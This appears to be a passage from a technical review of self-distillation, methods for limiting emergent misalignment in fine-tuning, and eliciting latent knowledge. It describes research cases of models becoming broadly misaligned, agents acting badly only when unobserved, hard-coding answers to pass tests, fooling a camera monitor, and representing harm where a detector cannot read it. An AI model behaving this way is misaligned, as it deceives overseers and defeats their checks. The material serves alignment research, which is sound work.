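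The likely cause is the one in the 12 × 15 example. A teacher with the answer doesn't need to check its work or change its approach, so it gives low probability to words that begin either. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found in one comparison that seeing the solution cut the probability of "wait" to about a third of its original value and the probability of "check" to about 78%. On hard problems, a model that has learned to use these words less is more likely to carry an early mistake through to the end.

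He and colleagues also trained models on the plain version of the loss. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, moved closer to its teacher, as intended, with the divergence falling from 0.064 to 0.045. But it got worse at mathematics, with its accuracy on AIME 2024 falling from 14.8% to 9.4% and its pass@16 from 43% to 30%. Its answers also shrank from 3,900 tokens to 2,500 on average.

### Do privileged solutions teach anything?

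If copying the teacher makes models worse, something else must explain the gains that Zhao and colleagues found. According to He and colleagues, the gains come from a cap in the loss on how much any one token could contribute. Zhao and colleagues had added the cap because they noticed that stylistic and connecting words had much higher divergence than mathematical ones.

The divergence at each position is a sum over the possible tokens. In the second row of the 12 × 15 example, "So" contributes $0.95\ln(0.95/0.70)=0.29$ and "Wait" contributes $0.05\ln(0.05/0.30)=-0.09$. He et al. capped each token's contribution at $10^{-7}$. The contribution of "So" is above the cap, so small changes in its probability don't affect the loss. Only the "Wait" term can still change the loss, and making "Wait" more likely reduces it.

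In general, if $p_i$ is the student's probability for token $i$, $q_i$ the teacher's, and $Q_C$ the teacher's total probability for the tokens over the cap, training moves the student toward

$$r_i=\begin{cases}q_i+Q_C\,p_i & \text{if token } i \text{ is under the cap,}\\ Q_C\,p_i & \text{if it is over the cap.}\end{cases}$$

For "Wait" this gives $0.05+0.95\times0.30=33.5\%$. The student started at 30% and the teacher is at 5%, so the capped loss pushes the student away from the teacher. It also raises the probability of the wrong product in the first row, 170, from 40% to 43%. As expected, the divergence grew during training in He and colleagues' runs with the cap. Qwen3-8B's answers became more than twice as long, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 26% to 50%.

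They then deliberately moved students away from the teacher, with a target proportional to $p^2/q$. In the example, this puts "Wait" at 78%. At that strength, answers grew so fast that by step 60 they all hit the 32,000-token limit and accuracy was zero. A much weaker push, which would put "Wait" at 35%, gave large and longer-lasting gains.

The most informative experiment gave the teacher the solution to a different problem. With the stronger push, students still reached 40%, 60% and 72% on AIME 2024 after 30 steps, in order of model size. These scores were close to the best results with the right solutions, so the gains can't have come from the content of the solutions. He and colleagues conclude that a privileged teacher works as a switch, making a model think less when it moves toward the teacher and more when it moves away.

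These models already have such a switch. Qwen3 can run with an explicit thinking mode on or off, and He and colleagues kept it off throughout. Zhao and colleagues had tested the same models with it on:

| AIME 2024 accuracy | Thinking off | Thinking off, after moving away from the teacher | Thinking on, no extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.4% | 41.0% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.1% | 67.1% | 74.9% |
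| Qwen3-8B | 27.1% | 73.8% | 75.8% |

The two groups used slightly different sampling settings, but their results clearly show that moving away from the teacher recovered much of the benefit of the thinking mode and added nothing beyond it. This supports the idea of a switch. It also means nobody has yet shown that the method helps a model that is already thinking at length.

Longer responses alone did not improve accuracy much. When the teacher saw only a final answer that matched the student's, training the student to move away from the teacher lengthened responses to about 32,700 tokens but raised accuracy only from 14.4% to 16.3%. When the final answers did not match, the same training cut the average response to 3.3 tokens.

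This evidence comes from one family of models and one type of training problem, so it does not show that privileged teachers never transfer knowledge. Zhao and colleagues ran their teacher in thinking mode and He and colleagues did not, so the cap may explain only part of the original gains.

### Which information to give the teacher

The most direct comparison of different kinds of privileged information comes from Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DOPD*. Qwen3-8B taught Qwen3-1.7B, and only the teacher's extra information changed. For the problem "find the slope of $3x^2+2x-5$ at $x=2$", a hint without execution might be "differentiate, then substitute the value of $x$". A hint with execution would also carry out the steps: $6x+2$, then 14. The tests were C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, and LiveBench, a general benchmark:

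| Privileged information | C-Eval | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 59.5 | 36.7 |
| Stepwise hints with execution | 63.1 | 38.9 |
| Stepwise hints without execution | 71.3 | 49.8 |
| Summarised hints | 65.8 | 43.6 |
| None | 63.0 | 39.4 |

The student scored 60.4 and 35.4 before training, so training with the final answer lowered its C-Eval score. Hints that left the student to work out the solution gave the best results by a wide margin.

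That margin is partly due to the method, which was not designed to run without privileged information. It compares a privileged teacher with a privileged student to decide how strongly to train on each token. Plain distillation from the same teacher scored 65.2 and 40.9, and against that baseline the advantage of hints on C-Eval falls from about eight points to six. Some of the remaining benefit may come from the knowledge of GPT-5.4, a much stronger model that wrote the hints.

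He et al. found that showing the teacher full solutions also lowered student scores when the teacher was a stronger model. One student averaged 53.6% over seven benchmarks when its teacher saw only the problem and 51.2% when the teacher also saw the solution.

Robert and Qader rank privileged information by how much of the solution it gives away. They consider final answers and worked solutions riskiest, followed by plans and hints, and then feedback on errors. They acknowledge that the evidence for this order is incomplete, and nobody has compared all the kinds in self-distillation on the same models. Kara and Ersoy, whom they cite, compared two of them. Training with a critique that copied the student's correct steps and rewrote only the wrong ones scored 5.27 points higher than training with the reference solution. The reference solution changed the teacher's probabilities everywhere,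 even where the student was already right, while the critique changed them mainly at the mistakes.

Another option is to show the teacher less of the solution. One method in the review takes the predictions of a teacher that has seen only the first half of the reasoning, then moves them 60% of the way toward those of a teacher that has seen all of it. If the first teacher gives the word "Wait" a probability of 25% and the second gives it 5%, the student's target is 13%. The method reduced the use of shortcuts by more than 20%. Showing the teacher marking criteria, which describe a good answer without giving one, preserved variety but improved accuracy only slightly.

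Results for agents don't fit this ranking. Penaloza and colleagues compared full records of a stronger model's actions, the names of the tools alone, and hints that the model being trained had written for itself from the records. In their version of self-distillation, the full records usually worked best, although they worked worst for Qwen3-8B on customer-service tasks. Perhaps these models mainly struggled to succeed at all, since Qwen3-8B completed only 3% of the customer-service tasks before training. The reward may also have limited the damage from copying a teacher that had information the student lacked.

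### New problems and new domains

Most of these results come from new problems of the kind used in training. He and colleagues also tested models that had trained only on mathematics on university science problems (SciBench) and logic questions (LogiQA). These are the scores before and after self-distillation with the capped loss:

| Model | AIME 2026 | SciBench | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.8 → 16.9 | 37.5 → 20.6 | 58.5 → 57.2 |
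| Qwen3-4B | 17.3 → 24.0 | 51.6 → 52.4 | 68.6 → 70.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.0 → 37.9 | 55.8 → 59.2 | 73.9 → 76.5 |

The smallest model nearly doubled its score on new competition problems but lost almost half its score in science. Its average over all seven benchmarks rose by a point, so a developer who looked only at the average would have judged the training a success. The larger models improved in both other domains, though much less than in mathematics.

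Model size made a similar difference for agents. Penaloza and colleagues trained models on customer service for a shop, then tested them on question-answering tasks that required a search tool. After self-distillation, Qwen3-4B did worse on these tasks than before training, while Qwen3-8B did better. Ordinary reinforcement learning made every model worse, but π-Distill made neither Qwen model worse. On airline customer service, which is closer to the training tasks, self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 6% to 14%, though this is only about four more successes in 50 tasks.

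Researchers still dispute whether self-distillation protects a model's earlier abilities better than reinforcement learning does. Robert and Qader cite one study in which self-distillation caused more forgetting when a model learned a series of tasks, and another, by Hübotter and colleagues, in which it caused less after a single task.

A short general instruction can transfer better than correct solutions. In *Instruct, Not Answer*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models to translate English into formal logic so that a program could check whether a conclusion followed. "All cats are animals" becomes $\forall x\,(\text{Cat}(x)\to\text{Animal}(x))$, where $\forall x$ means "for every $x$". The teacher received either the correct translation of each problem or one formatting instruction for all of them. The first instruction in the table was to write $\forall$ in every general rule, and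 the second was to use one name for each concept.

The scores show the change in the chance of getting four attempts at a problem all correct, compared with a teacher that had no privileged information. Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B:

| Trained on → tested on | Correct translation | "Write $\forall$" | "Use one name" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProverQA → ProverQA | +8.8 | +0.6 | +13.0 |
| ProverQA → ProofWriter | +1.5 | +14.5 | +5.4 |
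| ProverQA → ProntoQA | −5.5 | +5.2 | +0.1 |
| ProofWriter → ProofWriter | +5.0 | +17.1 | +0.5 |
| ProofWriter → ProverQA | −14.2 | +1.5 | +4.4 |

Correct translations improved performance on the dataset used in training but often reduced it on the others. The instruction to write $\forall$ suited ProverQA poorly and made almost no difference there. Yet a model trained on ProverQA with that instruction improved by 14.5 points on ProofWriter, far more than it did with correct translations or the instruction that worked best on ProverQA.

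The instruction suited the new dataset. Before training, the student left out $\forall$ in 29% of its answers on ProofWriter and 14% on ProverQA. To choose the instruction in advance, a developer would need to know which mistakes the model makes in the new setting. Even that is an imperfect guide, because "use one name" worked best on ProverQA although only 3% of the student's answers there contained the mistake it addresses. All three datasets also share a task and a notation, so the shift between them is much smaller than the shift from mathematics to science.

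## Controlling what a language model generalizes from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour far outside that task. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues trained models to answer programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trained models also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it was most pronounced in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

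The training answers fit more than one rule. A model that has learned "write insecure code" and a model that has learned "harm the user" could give the same answers to programming requests, so telling them apart would require other questions. Context influences which rule a model learns. When the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching, the same code did not make models misaligned on the standard test questions. Harmless answers can also cause some emergent misalignment, as Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* when they trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos.

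*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Models usually mastered the task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance. Developers should try early stopping first, but it requires a test that reveals the misalignment.

Several methods instead use human knowledge of the unwanted trait to keep the model from learning it. This knowledge is a direction in the model's activations, a sentence or a label, and the deployed model receives none of these. A fair test must also check whether the model learns a wanted trait, because a method that stopped all learning would also prevent misalignment. In one such test, the training data give reckless French-language advice about extreme sports, and the model should learn to speak French without becoming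 misaligned.

### Removing a direction from the activations

Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, blocks an unwanted concept inside the network. It has four steps:

1. Developers compare the model's activations before and after ordinary fine-tuning, and find the main directions in which they differ. They can also use features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into more interpretable parts.
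2. A person or another model reads the passages that activate each direction most and decides whether it represents the unwanted concept.
3. Developers fine-tune the model while removing the selected directions from its activations.
4. They deploy the fine-tuned model without the removal.

If $h$ is the model's activation vector at some layer, and the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the unwanted directions, the third step replaces $h$ with

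$$h-QQ^\top h .$$

Suppose activations have two dimensions and the direction for "harm the user" is $q=(0.6,\,0.8)$. The activation $(2,1)$ has a component of $0.6\times2+0.8\times1=2$ along $q$, so removing it gives $(2,1)-2q=(0.8,-0.6)$. The activation $(5,5)$ has a component of 7, and $(5,5)-7q$ is also $(0.8,-0.6)$. The two activations differed only in how much harm they represented, so later layers now receive the same input for both. Backpropagation also removes the gradient's component along $q$, so training can't reduce the loss by moving these activations along $q$.

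Removal can also damage the skill we want. If the first coordinate represented French, the removal would change an increase of 1 in that coordinate to $(0.64,-0.48)$. The new vector has length 0.8, so a fifth of the signal for French would be lost.

The broadest comparison, in *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026), tested CAFT and several alternatives on nine combinations of model and traits. The unwanted traits included sycophancy, hate speech and emergent misalignment. On average, CAFT balanced suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one less well than inoculation prompting or preventative steering, both described below. It did slightly better than inoculation prompting on three traits that a prompt could not reliably bring out, but it failed to suppress sycophancy in a base model (one not trained to follow instructions). The averages had wide error ranges.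 Riché and colleagues also took their directions from a model trained on the unwanted trait alone, so the original procedure might do better or worse.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) identifies a small set of internal features that control misalignment and discourages the model from strengthening them during fine-tuning. Across six kinds of training data, this reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% without harming performance on the target task. After prolonged fine-tuning, however, the misalignment returned, apparently through other features or layers. CAFT might have the same weakness, because it removes certain directions but leaves in place whatever in the training data leads the model to become misaligned.

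### Asking for the unwanted trait

In self-distillation, developers want the effect of the teacher's prompt to remain after the prompt is removed. In inoculation prompting, by contrast, developers add text to the training examples instructing the model to show an unwanted trait, then remove that instruction before deployment in the hope that the model will not show the trait without it.

Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary questions in English, often in capitals. When the prompts instead included an instruction about capitals, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. They then trained models on insecure code, cheating at tasks and unpopular tastes, with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The instruction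 greatly reduced emergent misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on other problems in a concurrent paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict the scores of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Every training review that mentioned ambience had a score of 3 or 4, and every other review had a lower score. In the test data, the correlation was reversed. The best inoculation prompt, which told the model in training that reviews mentioning ambience score higher, recovered most of the accuracy lost to this shortcut. Similar prompts about food or shoe size did much worse. The shortcut did not fully determine the score, because the model still had to tell a 3 from a 4. This made the problem easier than the bird problem with a separate background for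 each species.

In another experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a model only on programs that passed the visible test by hard-coding the answer. Two of four inoculation prompts made the model better at writing correct programs than it had been before training, probably because it learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions from these examples.

The recommended way to choose a prompt is to measure how strongly each candidate brings out the unwanted behaviour before training. In four experiments, this measure correlated with how well the prompt worked at 0.57 to 0.90. Small changes in wording can still matter. When the aim was to stop a model agreeing with users' wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

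Later work has reproduced the main effect. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% of answers to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion parameters. Riché and colleagues cite a 75–90% reduction in a production system trained by reinforcement learning. But suppressing a bad behaviour does not ensure a good one replaces it. In *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026), inoculated models rarely both rejected a user's false claim and gave the right answer.

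### Traits that return under particular prompts

A model can pass the usual tests and still have the trait. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, then tested it with other system prompts, the instructions that come before a conversation. The prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" made this model misaligned, but not the original GPT-4.1 or a version trained on secure code.

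They also inoculated GPT-4.1 against a persona. The training data included 90 answers that matched facts about Hitler, such as a liking for Wagner. Without inoculation, the model said its name was Hitler in 31% of tests. They then trained ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them gave that name at most 1% of the time without a system prompt, but with the inoculation prompt, the rate was close to 100%. Even the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back. With a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only under very similar prompts.

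Other remedies leave similar triggers, as Dubiński and colleagues found by adding features of the training data to the test questions:

| Training | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, with cue | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | Under 0.4% | 22.3% | Format the answer as a Python string |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near 0% | 0.4% | Format the answer as a Python string |
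| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% | Say the answer is for a class |

The last row changes the interpretation of the original control experiment. Asking for insecure code for a good reason had seemed to prevent emergent misalignment, but in GPT-4.1 it partly made the misalignment depend on that kind of request.

In production training, unlike in these experiments, models usually learn from answers they wrote themselves. Dubiński and colleagues therefore trained GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. Under the exact inoculation prompt, about 12% of its answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with about 22% after training on another model's answers. They saw no misalignment under prompts that were only similar to the inoculation prompt. Training on self-written answers also helped a second model but not a third.

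A prompt can bring back a trait without looking like the inoculation prompt. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared prompts by the internal state they produced just before the model answered. Similarity of these states was a better predictor than similarity of wording or meaning of which prompts would bring a trait back. Developers could use this measure to look for dangerous prompts, although the evidence is correlational and comes from one family of models.

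Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues tried to reduce these triggers in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026). They kept the inoculation prompt on examples with the unwanted trait but gave ordinary prompts to the 5% of examples without the trait. Across six test cases, this reduced the unwanted trait's return on average and preserved more of the wanted trait. Varied ordinary prompts reduced the unwanted trait's return more than a single standard prompt did. Besides the inoculation prompt, this version needs labels on some of the data so that developers can identify the clean examples.

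### Supplying the trait inside the network

Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds the unwanted trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning. To find its direction, called a persona vector, developers give the model instructions that ask for the trait and instructions that ask for its opposite. They average the activations for each set of answers and subtract one average from the other. During fine-tuning, they replace $h$ with

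$$h+\alpha v,$$

where $v$ is the persona vector and $\alpha$ sets its strength. They stop adding it before deployment.

In a simple linear picture, suppose the training answers require an activation of 5 along $v$ and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce all 5. If steering adds 3 during training, the weights only have to produce 2, so the deployed model has an activation of 2 once steering is removed. If steering adds 5, the activation produced by the weights stays at 0.

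In practice, the trait can survive quite strong steering. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination, which means stating invented facts. Without steering, the trait scores rose to between 89% and 100%. The table gives the scores with the strongest steering they tried, $\alpha=3$, and the share of harmful requests in a test called HarmBench that succeeded:

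| Model and unwanted trait | Trait score, steered | Harmful requests, unsteered | Harmful requests, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy | 28% | 8% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | 60% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, sycophancy | 76% | 48% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hallucination | 95% | 61% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 77% | 72% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, hallucination | 70% | 91% | 6% |

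The hallucination vector changed how often models refused harmful requests far more than it changed hallucination. General knowledge scores barely moved, so a developer who checked only those and the target trait would have missed the change in refusals. This side effect was mostly welcome, but after sycophancy steering, Qwen2.5-14B complied with 59% of unsafe requests in another test, up from 42%. Each result comes from a single training run. Riché and colleagues found that a strength of 5 worked better than 1, so Tang and colleagues may have used strengths too low to suppress the traits fully.

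Riché and colleagues' own method supplies the unwanted trait through an adapter, a small set of extra weights. They train this inoculation adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone, freeze it, and attach it while a second adapter learns the task. They then discard the inoculation adapter. The basic version strongly suppressed unwanted traits but kept less of the wanted trait than prompting or steering did. A version that could reduce the frozen adapter's effect on particular inputs kept more of the wanted trait.

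The inoculation adapters also worked for traits that the model would not or could not show on request. One task trained a model on French written in a cipher, to teach it French but not the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed because the model couldn't follow an instruction to use the cipher, while the adapters largely succeeded. The adapters also left far fewer triggers than inoculation prompts did. An automated auditor searched two of the nine cases and found no triggers that were absent before training. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a search can miss triggers.

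### Sending lessons to different parts of the network

Gradient routing lets the model learn the unwanted behaviour, but in a part of the network that developers can delete. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, use labels on training examples to decide which parameters each example may change. If $a$ is the output of some part of the network, they replace it in training with

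$$m\,a+(1-m)\,\mathrm{stop}(a),$$

where $\mathrm{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but passes no training signal back. The output is therefore $a$ whatever the mask $m$ is. With $m=1$ the example can change the weights that produced $a$, and with $m=0$ it can't.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a small language model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to write about forests. Forest stories, meaning those that mentioned trees, woods or forests, made up 20% of the data. During training, selected words in the stories labelled as forest stories mainly changed a set of extra neurons, which the researchers later deleted. When they labelled only some of the forest stories, this method removed the ability more effectively than discarding the labelled stories before training, but it did more damage to the model's ability to write other stories.

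Cloud and colleagues attribute this to what they call absorption. Once the extra neurons can predict words about forests, they also help predict the unlabelled forest stories, so the rest of the network has fewer errors to learn from. TRAM's separate output head for wrong labels was meant to work in a similar way.

Another experiment by Cloud and colleagues resembles the problem of graders who can't check every answer. An agent in a grid should go to a diamond and avoid a ghost, but the trainer can tell which one it reached only in some episodes. The agent can see whether the trainer will be able to tell. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to avoid the ghost when the trainer could tell, and to go to a nearby ghost when the trainer couldn't. With gradient routing, a separate part of the network learned each destination, and the researchers then used only the part for diamonds. When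 the trainer could check 5% of squares, this did about as well as other methods with six times as much checking. The method worked in a simple game where one part of the network could act sensibly on its own, which the researchers acknowledge won't be true in general.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) used an improved version to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, this balanced removing biology and keeping other knowledge better than data filtering did. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to models made of many "expert" subnetworks. Training on hazardous text can change only certain experts, and the model has to process general text without them.

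Routing is harder when the bad behaviour earns rewards. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses a monitor to flag cheating and directs what the model learns from flagged attempts into one of two adapters, which is then deleted. Cheating that the monitor misses earns a high reward and changes both adapters, so it can survive the deletion. Useful skills can also end up in the deleted adapter.

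Developers can use the same technique to build a named concept into a language model. Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model so that, in most layers, the word "California" could change only one coordinate of the activations. After training, they could make the model write about California by adding a single number to that coordinate. Related words such as "Sacramento" had also become associated with the coordinate without any labels, as had "Oregon" and "Texas". The coordinate therefore represented something broader than California, which is useful for removing a whole subject but would mislead someone who read it as a measure of California alone. Unlike a concept bottleneck, the design also doesn't force the model's answers to depend on the named concept.

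### What each method needs from people

| Method | What people supply | When this is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| CAFT | A judgement that certain directions are unwanted | The trait has no clear direction, or shares one with a useful skill |
| Inoculation prompting | A sentence that asks for the trait | The model can't or won't do as the sentence asks |
| Preventative steering | Instructions for the trait and its opposite | The two sets of answers hardly differ |
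| Inoculation adapter | Examples of the trait without the wanted skill | Such examples are scarce |
| Gradient routing | Labels on some of the training examples | Bad examples look like good ones |

Writing a sentence takes the least work of these methods, but all of them except CAFT require someone to know the unwanted trait before training. With CAFT, a reviewer can read what fine-tuning has changed and notice a trait that nobody expected, so it may be worth using for diagnosis even if another method is then used to block the trait. Labeling data for gradient routing takes a lot of work if people must read every example, but Cloud and colleagues needed only a list of 20 words to reduce a model's knowledge of virology.

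### Does the model simply have less to learn?

Tan and colleagues suggest that training changes the weights less for a trait the model already shows. Suppose the training answers are harmful and in French, and treat these as two separate choices. If the model gives the trained choice a probability of $p$, the ordinary training loss pushes up that choice's score with a strength of $1-p$. Without an inoculation prompt, both traits might start at 1%, so each gets a push of 0.99. If the prompt raises the probability of harm to 90%, the push toward harm falls to 0.10, while the push toward French stays at 0.99.

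Several results support this. Prompts that bring out more of the trait usually work better. In most cases, the training loss started lower with an inoculation adapter attached. A random adapter of the same size had almost no effect, and an adapter for the wrong trait worked less well than one for the right trait. Tan and colleagues also taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then suppressed Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did, though a similar association between Alice and capital letters worked only weakly.

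Other results don't fit this explanation. It implies that Wichers and colleagues' prompts should have had no effect, because none of them made the programming model cheat before fine-tuning, yet the prompts still reduced cheating afterward.

Riché and Warncke (2026) propose an additional explanation in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. A model may learn to show all the traits in its training data only when the training prompt is present, whatever that prompt says. In some of their seven test cases, irrelevant sentences, such as one about honey never spoiling, suppressed unwanted traits, occasionally as effectively as an inoculation prompt did. Fixed inoculation prompts also often suppressed the wanted trait. When the researchers used thousands of rephrasings of the inoculation prompt, so that no single sentence could become a trigger, the wanted trait usually recovered,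 but the unwanted one often did too. In the insecure-code case, rephrasing removed the benefit entirely.

They used one training run per result and weaker models than Tan and colleagues did, and they still think inoculation, when it works well, works mainly by targeting the unwanted trait. But their results explain why traits return under particular prompts. The remaining push toward harm still changes what the model learns, and "be harmful after this sentence" fits the training data as well as "be harmful" does.

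A prompt can also supply too much. If it makes the model give almost exactly the training answers, training teaches the model little, even of the intended skill. Riché and Warncke suspect that this explains some apparent successes.

The explanation fits CAFT less well than the other methods. Removing a direction does not make harmful answers more likely, so training still pushes the model to learn them and only one way of learning them is blocked. That would explain why the misalignment in *BLOCK-EM* returned through other features. In gradient routing, the part of the network marked for deletion gradually learns to supply the trait, which reduces the pressure on the rest of the network to learn it. If this is right, methods that supply a trait should hold up better under long training than methods that block it. But Wichers and colleagues saw early signs that inoculation prompting also weakens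 with more training, perhaps because the model forgets what the instruction means.

### Should training use interpretability at all?

CAFT and preventative steering depend on interpretability, the study of what a network's activations and weights represent. Researchers disagree about whether developers should use interpretability tools during training or keep them for checking the trained model.

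Supporters argue that these methods let developers design a model's behaviour deliberately. Labels on outputs don't determine whether a model learns to "write insecure code" or to "harm the user", but developers can influence which it learns if they have a tool that finds a direction for harm. Cloud and colleagues make a related case for supervising the inside of a network. When people can judge outcomes only imperfectly, rewarding good outcomes teaches a model to exploit the gaps in their oversight, as the agent in the grid did. Gradient routing avoids adding this incentive because it changes where in the network the model learns without changing the objective.

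Critics fear that training against a tool will make it useless as an independent check. Suppose a detector measures harm along $q=(0.6,\,0.8)$, and training penalises high readings. A model can reduce the penalty by becoming harmless, or by representing harm along $(0.8,-0.6)$, which is perpendicular to $q$, so the detector reads zero. The developers would see the same reading in both cases and could no longer tell them apart. The return of misalignment in *BLOCK-EM* gives this concern some support, because the blocked features no longer accounted for all of the misalignment.

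The danger depends on how training uses the tool. A penalty on the detector's reading directly rewards a model for evading the detector. CAFT doesn't, because it removes the component along $q$ during training, so that component has no effect on the loss. But the model can still learn the trait in other directions, so a low reading along $q$ afterwards is poor evidence that the trait is gone. Preventative steering reduces the pressure on the model to learn the trait, so it should also create less pressure to learn it in other directions. The same persona vector would still be a weak test of the result, because training took place with that vector added.

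Developers can reduce the risk by keeping some detectors out of training, as they do with test data. A held-out detector built from different data or for different layers would be more independent than a copy of the one used in training. To test whether this is enough, researchers could train models with one detector, deliberately leave a known bad behaviour in some of them, and check whether the held-out detector still finds it.

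## Labels from people who know less than the model

The methods so far rely on people who can tell good cases from bad ones when outlining a bird, grading a knee or recognising insecure code. Some of what capable models do will be too hard for people to check. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists as an open problem how to reward good behaviour that people can't efficiently judge. Intermediate labels can mislead a model in such cases, because it may learn to predict what the labellers will write instead of the facts they are trying to record.

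### Two reporters with the same training loss

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor receives camera footage and a plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these plans protect the diamond, but others replace it with a fake or feed false footage to the camera. The predictor must somehow represent the trick to predict the footage correctly in those cases.

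Developers therefore add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on cases that people can judge with confidence. Training might produce a direct translator, which converts the predictor's internal state into an honest answer. It might instead produce a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the footage would answer.

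Suppose developers have 1,000 cases that people can check, and the system then finds a plan that fools the camera:

| Case | Number | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | 700 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | 250 | No | No | No |
| A thief tapes a photograph over the lens, with its edge showing | 50 | No | No | No |
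| The camera receives false footage while a thief takes the diamond | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |

If both reporters assign 99% probability to each of their answers, each has an average loss of $-\ln 0.99\approx0.01$ on the 1,000 training cases. They would still be tied after another 9,000 cases of the same kind, just as more XOR answers could not show that a model had flipped both bits.

Having the same people label harder cases can make the problem worse. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 cases contain a swap that nobody noticed, so the label is "yes" although the diamond is gone. The direct translator's average loss rises to 0.056, while the human simulator's stays at 0.01. Training now favours the simulator because the simulator copies the labellers' mistakes.

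When the labels contain no mistakes, it is unclear which reporter training would produce. Christiano and colleagues think direct translation might be the more natural solution, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening. But they want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any training strategy if they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails. Their argument shows that both reporters can fit the labels, but it doesn't show that models usually become human simulators.

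### Labels from someone who knows what happened

Side information is extra data that a second training objective uses to help a model learn its main task. Developers minimise

$$L_{\text{main}}(f)+L_{\text{side}}(f,\beta),$$

where $f$ is the model they want and $\beta$ is a helper function that connects it to the side information. Predicting wing colour as an extra output is one example. For the vault, useful side information has to come from something other than the footage, since a human simulator can predict any label that a person bases on the footage alone.

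Christiano and colleagues suggest that a trusted operator could run the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks to check only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that all is well. A reporter that simulates the observer then gets the label wrong. At 99% confidence, each such label multiplies the odds in favour of the direct translator by 99, so three labels multiply them by nearly a million.

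This is a good reason to collect such labels even though they can't cover every case. Without them, the choice between the reporters depends entirely on the network's inductive biases. With them, training can at least rule out the simplest human simulator. Better-informed labellers rule out more, but in the worst case another wrong reporter always fits:

| Who provides the labels | Wrong reporter that still fits |
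|---|---|
| An observer who sees only the footage | One that simulates this observer |
| The operator who planned the trick | One that simulates a person who checks for every trick people could think of |
| An operator whom AI assistants have taught new science | One that simulates the best-informed person the assistants could produce |

The system might exploit a fact about transistors that no person understands, and the reporter in the second row would fail to report it. AI assistants could teach people such facts, but explaining everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation than training the predictor did. Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only slightly more computation than ordinary training, because developers might not use one that needs much more.

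*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tells the model during training how good the oversight of each example is and, once the model is in use, asks it for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The model might learn how answers should change as oversight improves. But no training example comes from an ideal evaluator, so the model could instead learn to satisfy the best evaluator it has seen.

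### Judging the knowledge instead of the answers

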